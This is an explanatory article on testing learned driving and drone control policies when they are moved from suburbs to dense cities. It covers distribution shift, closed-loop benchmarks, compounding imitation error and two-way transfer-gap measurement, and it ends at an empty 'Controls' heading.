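# Learned control policies moved from suburbs to dense cities: transfer tests and the assurance of deployed robots

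## What a learned control policy is and what it means to move one

A learned control policy is a rule, produced by training rather than written by an engineer, that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movement. Self-driving cars, drones and delivery robots all use such policies, and their builders often want to train them in one kind of place and operate them in another. For example, a delivery car's policy might come from months of driving on wide residential streets, where holding the lane at a steady speed nearly always worked. In its new city centre, a van is double-parked in the lane, a cyclist is coming up on the left, and a pedestrian crossing is beyond the van, out of view of every camera. The car has to slow down in case someone is on the crossing, and then either wait or pull out in front of the cyclist.

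Something similar happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to *ODI Resume* (2026), which the US road-safety regulator NHTSA issued to open its investigation, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school and was struck by a driverless Waymo robotaxi, suffering minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before contact, as reported in *Child struck by Waymo near elementary school in Santa Monica* (Cota-Robles, 2026). Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported the company's position that the vehicle performed exactly as planned. The regulator wanted to know whether the car had shown appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, which depends mostly on how it was driving before the child appeared. The crash shows how much a few metres of blocked view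 can matter, but it isn't evidence about a move from suburb to city, because none of these accounts covers where Waymo trained the system.

Moving a policy from a suburb to a dense city raises three questions: whether it still performs as well, how to test that, and what a company may claim based on the test, for instance in a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use).

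### The control loop and two ways to learn

A policy runs in a loop. Sensors deliver an observation, the policy computes an action, the vehicle moves, and the movement changes the next observation. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a driving simulator of the same name, gives a simple example. At each step, the policy receives 240 distance readings that reach up to 50 metres from the car, a few numbers on the car's own state (speed, heading, steering, distance to the road edges), and the positions of route checkpoints ahead. It returns steering and acceleration or braking. The simulator applies these, advances the world by one step and computes the readings again. A pedestrian fully hidden behind a van changes none of the 240 readings, so the policy can allow for hidden pedestrians only by responding to the van.

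Most driving policies learn by imitation. Engineers record human or other expert drivers and adjust a neural network until its output for each recorded observation is close to what the driver did. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call imitation the dominant source of training signal in their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. It dominates mainly because recordings of ordinary driving are plentiful. But good drivers rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from it. Once the policy drifts half a metre from where a human would have been, it receives observations that are rare in the training data, its next action is a little worse, and the errors compound. Some developers respond by artificially shifting the recorded car off its path and adding examples of returning to it.

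Reinforcement learning doesn't require a demonstrator. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and a formula assigns a reward to the outcome. Training then makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In MetaDrive, the car earns reward for forward progress and a smaller amount for speed. It also gains 10 on arrival and loses 5 for crashing or leaving the road. A crash ends the run, so the car can earn no further reward. The formula doesn't reward slowing down beside a parked van, so the policy will learn to do so only if something comes out from behind one in enough training runs.

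So under either method, the policy's behaviour near the van depends on how often parked vans mattered in training. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it is used in.

### The score, and zero-shot transfer

To find out whether performance survives a move one needs a number. Write J(π, e) for the score of policy π in environment e, meaning the expected result of a run that starts from a situation drawn at random from that environment:

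J(π, e) = E[ g(π, s) ], with s drawn from e

Here s is a situation (a street with its traffic, weather and time of day), g is the result of letting π drive through it, and E[ ] is the average over situations, each weighted by how often it occurs. If g is 1 when the car reaches its destination and 0 otherwise, J is the success rate. If g is 1 when the car hits something and 0 otherwise, J is the collision rate, and lower is better. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) uses the textbook version, in which g adds up the rewards along the run and discounts later ones. Li and colleagues preferred the success rate for tests on unfamiliar roads because total reward varies with road length and traffic density.

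J depends on both the policy and the environment, so moving a policy can change its score even if it handles each kind of street equally well in both places. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a policy succeeds on 99% of clear streets and 80% of streets with a blocked lane. It scores about 98% in a suburb where 5% of streets have a blocked lane, and 89.5% in a city centre where half of them do.

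Composite scores need even more care, because they can give the same score to results that no robotaxi operator would treat as the same. Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a factor of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route with no other infractions therefore scores 50, the same as a car that commits no infractions but stops for good halfway.

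Zero-shot transfer means using the policy in the target environment, where it is meant to work, with no further training there. Engineers freeze the policy after training it in the source environment and measure J in the target. Korkmaz defines a generalisation test similarly, as running a trained policy after changing what it observes or how the environment responds. Adding a new map of the target streets or lowering the speed limit does not count as training, so two results labelled "zero-shot" can differ a good deal in how much help the policy had.

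Li and colleagues trained policies on different numbers of computer-generated maps and tested them on maps held back from training. A policy trained on a single map did far worse on the unseen maps than on its own, and the gap narrowed as the number of training maps grew. But all the maps were built from the same set of straights, curves, ramps, roundabouts and junctions, so the test was more like moving a policy to the next neighbourhood than from a suburb to a city. They also tried a harder move, testing the same policies on 100 real road scenes from Waymo's recordings, and found that extra variety among the generated maps brought no improvement. Variety in training seems to help when it is the right kind, which adding more maps does not guarantee.

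### Tests on recordings and tests that let the policy drive

An open-loop test runs the policy on a recorded drive without letting it control the car. At each moment the policy plans the next few seconds, and the test scores that plan against the recording, usually by its distance from the path the human driver took. These tests are cheap and repeatable, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they cannot measure accumulating error, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake, because the policy's actions have no effect on what comes next.

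In a closed-loop test they do. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro NCAP*, built one out of recorded city drives, and it repeats four steps:

1. A renderer produces the camera images that the car would receive from its current position.
2. The policy turns them into a planned path.
3. A controller converts the path into steering and acceleration.
4. A model of the vehicle moves the car forward by one step.

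Wang and colleagues give an example of how far the results of the two kinds of test can diverge. A plan that is slightly too slow over four seconds loses perhaps 2% on the progress part of an open-loop score. If the policy drives that way for several minutes, the car misses a green light, waits out the red, falls behind schedule and finally runs out of time, and its score for the route is close to zero. They offer this as a plausible mechanism and did not measure it.

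The simplest scenario that Ljungbergh and colleagues tested resembles the double-parked van. They placed a stationary vehicle in the car's own lane, about four seconds ahead at its current speed. Other closed-loop scenarios included oncoming and crossing vehicles. UniAD and VAD, two widely cited planners that turn camera images into a path, do well on ordinary recordings, but both failed severely in these scenarios, even though their perception components had registered the surroundings accurately. The renderer could only handle rigid objects, so the test did not cover pedestrians.

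Two papers from 2023 suggest that planners that fail like this scored well because the recordings used to test them were too easy. Both papers used nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded urban drives, and on most of its streets, continuing as before is nearly the right answer. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the car's own past motion, with no camera or laser data. Its average distance error was about 20% lower than that of methods that used sensors, although those methods did better on collisions. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that blanking every camera image fed to VAD destroyed its perception but barely hurt its planning score, as long as it still received the car's speed and similar data.

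This matters when comparing suburbs with cities. If continuing as before is nearly correct on urban recordings, it is probably even closer to correct on wide residential streets, where an open-loop score could make almost any policy look good.

The evidence against open-loop testing is mixed. Across seven planners, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between distance error and closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). Seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but UniAD had the smallest error and the second-worst driving score. A newer open-loop score, which checks the plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress, ranked eight planners in much the same order as the closed-loop test (rank correlation 0.90). The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which scored best of the eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road but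 came fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but that explanation looks doubtful because, by their own description, the protocol behind these eight scores counts slowness separately.

*DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that rebuilds recorded traffic in simulation, argues more generally that open-loop scores are informative when the recorded scenes are varied and hard. On its scenes, the camera-free network of Zhai and colleagues had the largest distance error and also drove worst. The paper still calls closed-loop testing essential, which seems right. None of these studies moves a policy from a suburb to a dense city, but they help in choosing which kind of score to compare between the two. For a claim about driving, it should be a closed-loop score.

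### The policy and the rest of the robot

Even a closed-loop score may not measure the policy itself. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) examines how Bench2Drive converts a planner's output into steering. Bench2Drive's standard controller computes one steering angle towards a point about four metres ahead on the planner's own path, and another towards the next target point on the prescribed route. It uses the route angle whenever that is the smaller of the two, or when the car has strayed far from its line. This was meant to steady the car on straight roads, but in some scenarios the controller overrode the planner in more than half of all frames.

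They switched the override off and ran UniAD and VAD again on a ten-route subset.

| What drove the car | Driving score with override | Driving score without |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 |
| Constant 5 m/s towards the route point, no sensors | 48.57 | not applicable |

UniAD went from successfully completing three routes in ten to completing none, while VAD hardly changed. The car in the third row, which ignores its sensors entirely, came within five points of both planners. Wang and colleagues put the variation between repeated runs of a single model in CARLA at about the same size. Ten routes is a small sample, but UniAD's fall of 34 points is far too large to attribute to noise of that size.

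If that controller is behind the double-parked van, getting round the van takes a sharp turn of the wheel, but the route point lies more or less straight ahead. The controller will tend to use the gentler steering angle, which leads into the van. The same override would look like smooth driving on an empty residential street.

The rest of the system can also compensate for a policy's weaknesses. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) presents a layer that wraps a frozen planner and improves its closed-loop driving without retraining. Deployed robots usually have many such layers. Maps supply lanes and speed limits, a conventional planner may choose among the paths that the network proposes, fixed rules can veto a path that leaves the road or passes too close to something, and a remote operator may advise a car that is stuck. NHTSA's investigation of the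 robotaxi in Santa Monica concerns a complete system of this kind. Testing a policy alone therefore doesn't establish how the product will perform. The product may be safer than its policy, or it may depend on a map or a rule that suits the suburb and fails in the city centre.

Guan and colleagues want authors to report the controller, the safety wrapper and the recovery mechanism along with the score. Without those details, a reader who sees that a policy's score fell ten points in the city cannot tell whether the policy or the controller caused the drop.

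## What changes between a suburb and a dense city

A driving policy receives distances, images and speeds rather than the label "suburb" or "city", so the kind of place affects it only through what tends to turn up in those readings. The labels are also vague. A town planner would class an inner suburb of terraced houses with cars parked on both sides as suburban, even though its streets are crowded for a delivery robot. For testing, it is better to describe places by measurable properties. An environment class is a family of places whose measurements fall within stated ranges. With illustrative figures, one class could be all streets with fewer than 0.02 fixed obstacles per square metre, a clear view of at least 60 metres and traffic below 50 km/h.

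### Variables in place of labels

| Variable | A way to measure it | What a dense city usually changes |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle density | Fixed objects per square metre of usable space | Fewer straight paths are free |
| Road density | Kilometres of road per square kilometre | More junctions and turns per trip |
| Moving people and vehicles | Number within 50 metres of the robot | More movements to predict at once |
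| Sight distance | Metres to the nearest spot that could hide someone | Less warning |
| Junction types | Shares with signals, stop signs, roundabouts or no control | Different rules of priority |
| Speed | Typical speed of traffic | Lower, so more time per metre |
| Wind (drones) | Average speed and gusts between buildings | Sudden pushes off the path |
| Satellite positioning (drones) | Position error in metres | Larger errors, because buildings block and reflect signals |

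The rows interact, so no single row determines how hard a street is to drive. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 10 metres from 30 km/h. If a parked van leaves 15 metres of warning, only the slower car can stop in time for a person who steps out from behind the van. A city street with short views and slow traffic may therefore leave a policy more margin than a suburban road with longer views and faster traffic.

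The labels "suburb" and "dense city" work badly where conditions change with the time of day. Outside a suburban school at closing time, dozens of children are on the pavement for twenty minutes, and a row of waiting cars hides most of them. The road layout is still suburban, but the number of moving people and the short sight distance are closer to those of a city centre. A city centre at 4 a.m. still has its junctions and blind corners but hardly any people. A company could truthfully report thousands of kilometres of city driving from that hour, but they would be weak evidence of how its robots perform at midday. An environment class therefore needs to include either a time of day or, better, measured traffic.

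Other differences have nothing to do with density. Traffic in Boston and Singapore, the two cities in some well-known transfer experiments, keeps to opposite sides of the road, and neither city is clearly the denser place to drive. If a policy fails after moving from one to the other, crowding is probably not the reason. A real move from a suburb to a city, by contrast, changes most rows of the table at once, so a lower score doesn't show which of them mattered. The robotaxi company Cruise compared San Francisco with suburbs by counting how often particular events occurred, which at least separates some of the rows, while a simulator can change one row at a time.

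Drones need their own rows in the table because wind affects their flight. In *Navigation in a Three-Dimensional Urban Flow Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tonti and Vinuesa (2025) trained drone policies to fly through simulated turbulent air around two buildings, one half as tall as the other. They tested the policies on 1,000 random pairs of start and goal positions. The best policy, which had also learned to predict the wind, reached the goal 97.6% of the time. A classical planner that computed its route once, from a single snapshot of the wind, reached the goal 61.3% of the time and crashed on all the other flights. This comparison overstates the effect of the wind because the planner, unlike the learned policies, could not correct its course after take-off.

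The weakest of the three learned policies reached the goal on 86.7% of flights and crashed on 0.5%, so about 13% of its flights ended without reaching the goal or crashing. Judged only by crashes, it would have looked about as good as the best policy. Tonti and Vinuesa did not fly any of the three policies over open ground, so their results can't show how much harder the wind makes flying in a city than in a suburb.

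### What obstacle density does to a straight path

Obstacle density is the easiest variable to use in a calculation. Obstacles can be modelled as a Poisson process, which places them at random with an average of d per square metre, so that the number in one patch of ground is independent of the number in any separate patch. *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest* (Karaman and Frazzoli, 2012) uses this model for the trees that a fast-flying bird has to avoid.

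A strip of ground with area A then contains dA obstacles on average. To find the chance that it contains none, cut it into n tiny cells, each with a probability dA/n of holding an obstacle. They are all empty with probability (1 − dA/n)ⁿ, and as the cells shrink this approaches

P(strip is clear) = exp(−dA)

A robot one metre wide can pass among obstacles one metre across only if the centre of every obstacle is at least a metre to the side of the robot's centre line. Ten metres of travel therefore require a strip of about 20 square metres that is free of obstacle centres.

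| Obstacles per m² | Chance that the strip is clear | Average distance to the first obstacle | Strips with two or more | Strips with five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.82 | 50 m | 1.8% | 0.0002% |
| 0.04 | 0.45 | 12.5 m | 19% | 0.14% |
| 0.16 | 0.04 | 3.1 m | 83% | 22% |

At the lowest density, going straight ahead for ten metres succeeds about four times in five, so a policy that has learned little else will look competent over short distances. At the highest density, it succeeds about once in 25 attempts. Longer trips are also harder. Over 100 metres at the lowest density, the strip covers 200 square metres and has only a 0.14 chance of being clear. The formula describes the task, but only experiments can measure how well a trained policy will cope with it at each density.

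Real streets are less random than this. Parked cars line the kerb, so a street can be full of obstacles and still have a clear lane. A single double-parked van can also block the lane on an otherwise empty street. The random model has limits even in woodland. Karaman and Frazzoli cite a finding that around 30% of forest inventory plots in Finland were consistent with a Poisson distribution. A report of a street's obstacle density should probably also include the share of ten-metre strips that are clear.

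In Karaman and Frazzoli's model, the bird flies forward at a constant speed and can move sideways only at a limited rate. If it flies forward five times as fast as it can move sideways, everything it can reach lies within a cone about 23 degrees wide. Their main result is a proof that the bird has a critical speed. Above that speed, it will eventually hit a tree with probability one, even if it knows the position of every tree in advance and plans perfectly. Below it, a path that never hits a tree exists with probability one, although a bird that sees only nearby trees might not find it.

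The result is for an idealised flat forest and a bird that can't stop, whereas a delivery robot can. It still affects how to interpret a score. If a drone keeps its suburban speed in a much more crowded place, it may be attempting something no policy could do, in which case the extra crashes aren't evidence that its policy transferred badly.

### Four kinds of shift

The term distribution shift covers several different changes, and it helps to keep four of them apart because they need different repairs.

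Known situations may become more frequent. In the table above, strips with two or more obstacles make up 1.8% of what a robot meets at the lowest density and 83% at the highest. A policy trained at the lowest density has dealt with such strips, but rarely. When the frequency of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same, the change is called covariate shift. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) also describes a related change, label shift, in which the frequency of the answers changes but the inputs belonging to each answer look the same. Its example is a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians.

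Other situations are entirely new to the policy. Strips with five or more obstacles make up 22% of the total at the highest density and about one in 440,000 at the lowest. A policy trained on 100,000 strips at the lowest density has probably never seen one, while a policy trained on ten million has seen about twenty. So whether a situation is rare or unseen depends partly on the amount of training data. But some things, such as trams, may be absent from the suburb altogether, and then no amount of driving there will provide an example.

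Other people may also behave differently. Suppose the street looks the same and everyone is standing in the same place, but pedestrians in the city step out as soon as a car slows down, while those in the suburb waited for it to stop. In Korkmaz's terms, this is a change in how the environment responds, since other road users are part of the policy's environment. An open-loop test will miss much of this change.

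Finally, the same observation may call for a different action. When the road to the right is clear, a car at a red light in most American suburbs may turn right after stopping, but in New York City it may do so only if a sign allows it. The camera image can be identical in both places. More driving in the suburb won't solve this, and pooling recordings from both places will help only if the policy also gets some indication of where it is. Without that, it can at best learn how often drivers turn at such lights overall.

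This last change is usually called concept shift, but usage varies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines it narrowly, as a change in the right answers while the inputs stay the same. Sinha and colleagues use it for any fundamental change in how the data arise, for instance when something important that the model can't observe differs between training and use. Their definition fits the red light well, because the policy lacks the local rule. If the policy had a map that included the rule, the problem would become an ordinary one again.

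### A lower score with no loss of skill

The earlier example of blocked lanes showed that a change in frequencies can lower a score by itself. Keep its invented success rates, now 99% in simple situations and 80% in crowded ones, and its suburb, where 5% of situations are crowded and the policy scores 98.05%. In a city where 60% are crowded, the score is

0.40 × 99% + 0.60 × 80% = 87.6%

The raw drop, the score at home minus the score in the target environment, is 10.45 points, although the policy has not changed.

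The overall score is more misleading when a policy moves from the city to the suburb. Suppose a policy trained in this city also scores 87.6% there, and something about the suburb cuts its success in crowded situations from 80% to 50%. Its overall score still rises by about nine points, to 96.55%, even though it has become much worse at the situations that matter most for safety.

Engineers can use the same arithmetic to forecast the policy's score in the city if nothing else changed. They measure its success rate for each kind of situation in the suburb, then weight those rates by how often each kind occurs in the city. If the measured score in the city is well below the forecast, one of the other three shifts has probably occurred, or the categories are too coarse. For example, a "crowded" street may contain three cyclists in the suburb and thirty in the city.

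The forecast's accuracy depends on the data for situations that are rare in the suburb. In the example, a thousand suburban test runs include only about 50 crowded ones. If 40 of those 50 succeed, the success rate is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. Because crowded situations make up 60% of those in the city, the forecast of 87.6% has a margin of nearly 7 points. Testers would want more runs in crowded parts of the suburb, perhaps at the school gate, before relying on the forecast.

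Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a more general version of this accounting for prediction models. In their example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia predicts whether a person has a job. It is right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland. To find out why, they compare the two states on people who are reasonably common in both. Write P for the home population, Q for the target, S for this shared group, and R_P and R_Q for the model's error rate on a given kind of person in each state. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

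E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first part of the increase in error comes from hard but familiar cases that have become more common. The second is extra error on the same kinds of people, which means the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed. The third comes from cases that were rare or missing in the suburb. Cai and colleagues match each part to a repair. If the first part is large, giving the hard cases more weight in training may be enough. A large second part requires new data from the city or additional inputs, and a large third part requires examples of the missing cases.

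Cai and colleagues' default choice of shared group gives 1.7, 0 and 8.7 points for the invented driving policy. The zero is useful because it shows that the policy handles each kind of situation as well as before. The 8.7 points are for situations that are rare in the suburb, and the method includes most of the effect of crowded streets there because those streets are twelve times as common in the city. This doesn't indicate a failure on new situations, since the policy has met crowded streets before and its skill on them hasn't changed. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the first and third parts may not mean much.

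### How small errors compound

In the census example, the model's answer about one person doesn't affect who comes next, but a policy's steering affects what it encounters next. Two policies in the same city will therefore encounter different mixtures of simple and crowded streets, and will even be in different positions within a lane.

For policies that learn by imitation, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on total error grows with the square of the episode's length. The reasoning is short. Suppose that the policy chooses a wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations that its teacher visited, and that an episode lasts T steps. At each step there is a chance of about ε that it makes its first mistake. It may then be somewhere the teacher never went, with no example to follow, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step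 wrong. A first mistake at step t therefore costs up to T − t further mistakes, and adding these up over all t gives about εT²/2. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the guarantee as

C(policy) ≤ C(teacher) + T²ε

where C is the total cost of an episode, with a cost of at most 1 per step. They note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost really does grow this fast.

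With an error rate of one in a thousand, a policy would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps if mistakes had no consequences. In the worst case just described, the expected number is about 5, and for 200 steps it is about 19. City driving tends to mean longer episodes for the same distance. If the policy acts ten times a second, a two-kilometre trip takes 1,440 steps at an average of 50 km/h and 3,600 at 20 km/h. That is 2.5 times as many steps, and the bound is more than six times as large.

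Most mistakes aren't that serious, because a driver can usually recover. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the episode length T. But this bound requires ε to be the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into. They proposed DAgger to keep that rate low. The learner drives, the teacher records what it would have done in each situation, and the learner trains again on all the answers collected so far.

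The quantity u seems likely to differ between suburbs and cities. On a wide residential street, a car that has drifted half a metre has several seconds to correct its path. Between a row of parked cars and an oncoming bus, the same drift may already have caused a collision, which no teacher can undo. A policy could therefore make the same small errors in both places, with far worse consequences in the city. None of these papers measured u on real streets, so this is an inference from the formula.

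Later results differ from the quadratic picture in both directions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that pure imitation can do better than the old bound without further help from the teacher. They trained policies with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the teacher's action. If the teacher is deterministic and the policy uses one rule at every step, the policy's shortfall in reward relative to the teacher grows only in proportion to T. If the total reward stays within a fixed range however long the episode is, the guarantee doesn't depend on length. These results assume that the learner can choose the teacher's own policy. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitators worse.

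Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about actions that can take any value in a range, such as steering angles. They constructed control problems in which the error in use exceeds the error on the teacher's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. These problems look harmless because the physical system damps out disturbances by itself and the teacher is smooth and deterministic. The result holds for any algorithm that learns only from the teacher's data and produces a similarly smooth, deterministic policy.

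There are ways to avoid this exponential growth in error, and roboticists already use some of them. A policy can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, which is called action chunking, or draw its actions from a more complicated probability distribution. It also helps if the teacher's driving varies enough to cover the area around the ideal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites the negative result as its reason for studying chunking and data collection, arguing that a different learning procedure alone can't prevent the exponential growth.

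The two sets of results are compatible, since one relies on favourable assumptions and the other concerns problems built to be difficult. The walking robot of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, which suggests that exponential growth isn't the normal case. But all of this theory assumes that the learner operates in the environment where its teacher gave the demonstrations, and a policy moved from a suburb to a city does not. After the move, the error rate per step may be higher from the first step, because the car can start in a situation unlike any in the recordings. The bounds may therefore underestimate the error in the city even when they hold in the suburb.

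### Not knowing which environment this is

Even a policy that makes no mistakes in training can behave badly in a new place, because training never required it to identify what kind of place it is in. Ghosh and colleagues make this argument for reinforcement learning in general, using the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that affects the outcome. Driving is partially observable in the ordinary sense because, for example, a van can hide a pedestrian.

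Their claim is that limited training has the same effect even when the sensors hide nothing. After training on a limited set of streets, an agent has experience that fits many different possible environments. When it arrives on a new street, it can see every object and still not know which of those environments it is in, for example whether drivers here let a robot merge. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, because what the agent lacks is knowledge of the environment. In the notation used for scores, with D for the training experience, the policy that will do best on average in new places maximises

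Σ p(e | D) × J(π, e), summed over possible environments e

where p(e | D) is the probability of environment e given that experience. Ordinary training instead maximises the average score over the training environments themselves, and the two aims can favour different behaviour.

Suppose a robot car comes up behind a stationary van. On half of all streets, the van is the last vehicle in a queue and will soon move, so the car should wait. On the rest, the driver is making a delivery, so the car should go round. The policy is trained on 40 streets with recognisable buildings, and each street always has a queued van or always has a delivery van. The policy can learn which streets have queues, act at once and score perfectly. On new streets it has no basis for choosing, so it will be wrong about half the time whichever action it favours. If it favours waiting, it may stay behind a delivery van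 indefinitely.

A more careful policy would wait five seconds to see whether the van moves before pulling out. This would work well on any street, but on each of the 40 training streets it would be slower than a policy that has already learned whether the van will move. Training that rewards speed will therefore tend to remove the waiting that the new street requires.

Sequential decisions differ from ordinary prediction in how they can handle uncertainty. A model that labels photographs gives one answer per photograph, so when uncertain, its best option is the most likely label. An agent that acts over time can try something cautious, learn from the result and adjust what it does next. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that methods that generalise well in prediction may fail in reinforcement learning if they don't account for this kind of uncertainty.

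The argument convincingly explains why training on few environments leads to overconfident behaviour, but it is less clear how much it helps with a move to a dense city. With thousands of varied training streets, a policy can no longer recognise each one, and checking before acting starts to improve results during training. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that extra simulated maps narrowed the gap on unseen maps of the same type. But if all those streets are suburban, training provides almost no information about how city drivers merge or how long city vans remain stationary. The probabilities p(e | D) for the city then come mostly from the engineers' prior assumptions, and a policy can hedge only against possibilities they included.

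## How to design a transfer test in both directions

A policy trained in the suburbs learns little about the city, so its makers have to test it there. Its score can be lower in the city than in the suburbs without any loss of skill, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Comparing the two scores therefore doesn't show how much of the drop comes from where the policy trained. To measure that, testers need a second policy trained in the city. Running both policies in both places is a two-way transfer test, and it takes little extra work once both policies exist.

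### The two-by-two table

Let π_sub be a policy trained in the suburb and π_city a policy trained in the city with the same method and budget. The test produces four scores.

| | Tested in the suburb | Tested in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the suburb | J(π_sub, sub) | J(π_sub, city) |
| Trained in the city | J(π_city, sub) | J(π_city, city) |

Three differences between these scores describe the move from suburb to city:

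raw drop = J(π_sub, sub) − J(π_sub, city)

difficulty difference = J(π_sub, sub) − J(π_city, city)

transfer gap = J(π_city, city) − J(π_sub, city)

The difficulty difference subtracts the local policy's score, J(π_city, city), and the transfer gap adds it, so the score cancels and their sum is the raw drop.

The transfer gap and the difficulty difference call for different responses. Training on city data may close the transfer gap, but the difficulty difference would remain, since even the city-trained policy scores that much lower. Reducing that difference requires other changes, such as better sensors, lower speeds or a different learning method.

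For the move from city to suburb, the difficulty difference changes sign, so averaging the raw drops over both directions cancels it and leaves the average transfer gap. The sign change also explains how a policy's score can rise after a move even though it performs worse than a local policy. If a city policy scores 80% at home and 90% in the suburb, where a local policy scores 97%, the transfer gap is 7 points.

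Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, applied the same decomposition to over 14,000 moves of language models between kinds of text, such as from book reviews to airline reviews. Among models trained for a specific task, the difficulty difference accounted for 75% to 96% of the variance in the raw drop in five of the seven tasks. These percentages are partly due to the raw drop including the difficulty difference, but they still suggest that many large drops come mainly from moving to harder material. The percentages may be quite different for robots, whose errors compound.

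Without local policies, testers can't make this split. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a preprint from an AI-run research project on a four-legged robot, describes a one-way test. The project trained policies among 0.04 trees per square metre and tested them at six densities from 0.01 to 0.16. The preprint reports that density reduced success much more than the shape or size of the obstacles did. But a denser forest is harder for any robot because clear straight paths become rare, so a one-way test can't show how much of the drop is due to transfer.

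A company entering its first city has no city policy to compare with. It can instead run the two-way test in simulation, or between places where it already has data, and treat the result as a rough guide to the real move.

### A drone study with all four scores

An early simulation study, now mainly of historical interest, has all the numbers needed. In *Air Learning* (2019), Krishnan, Boroujerdian and colleagues trained drone policies to reach a random goal in a walled arena 50 metres square. One version of the arena was empty, another had five to ten fixed obstacles, and a third had five fixed obstacles and up to five moving ones. The policy received a depth image, its velocity and the relative position of the goal, and chose among 25 actions. The success rates given here are from the revised study, published in a journal as *Air Learning* (2021).

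| Policy trained with | Tested with no obstacles | Tested with fixed obstacles | Tested with moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 91% | 53% | 32% |
| Fixed obstacles | not reported | 84% | not reported |
| Moving obstacles | 89% | 74% | 61% |

The policy trained in the empty arena scored 91% there and 32% among moving obstacles, a drop of 59 points. The policy trained among moving obstacles scored only 61% there, so 30 points of the drop are due to the difference in difficulty and 29 to the transfer gap. About half of the drop would therefore remain even after training among moving obstacles. In the other direction, the score rose by 28 points, which is the 30-point difference in difficulty minus a transfer gap of 2 points.

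In the arena with fixed obstacles, the policy trained without obstacles had a raw drop of 38 points, 7 from difficulty and 31 from transfer. When the obstacles moved, its score fell another 21 points, but the transfer gap stayed about the same. So the policy's lack of practice with obstacles lowered its score by about 30 points in either case, and the movement mostly made the task harder for the local policy too.

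Each of these numbers comes from only 100 test flights, so the gaps between them are imprecise. If the flights are independent, the reverse transfer gap of 2 points has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. The true gap could be 10 points, or the policy from the harder arena could be better in the empty arena. The gap of 29 points has a margin of about 13 points, so it is clearly above zero.

The two policies also differed in size. Krishnan and colleagues tried 15 network designs in each arena and kept the best, which had 40.3 million parameters in the empty arena and 161.8 million among moving obstacles. Both gaps therefore reflect network size as well as training arena. If size helps, the larger network would have scored more than 91% had it been trained in the empty arena, so the reverse gap of 2 points understates the effect of the training arena, and the gap of 29 points in the other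 direction overstates it. Separating the two effects would require training both networks in both arenas, which gives eight scores instead of four.

In the original version of June 2019, Krishnan and colleagues described a single network design for both policies. The policy trained without obstacles scored 100% in its training environment and 21% among moving obstacles, while the policy trained among moving obstacles scored 56% in its training environment and 84% in the empty arena. Of the first policy's 79-point drop, 44 points are due to difficulty and 35 to transfer. The gap in the reverse direction is 16 points, compared with 2 in the revision. But the obstacles in the original version moved at 5 to 10 metres per second, compared with 1 to 2.5 in the revision, so network size isn't the only possible reason for the change.

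None of the arenas resembles a city. The most crowded had at most ten obstacles in 2,500 square metres, or 0.004 per square metre, less than half the lowest density in the earlier table of strips. The study's arithmetic is useful, but its results are weak evidence of how a drone would perform between real buildings.

### Controls

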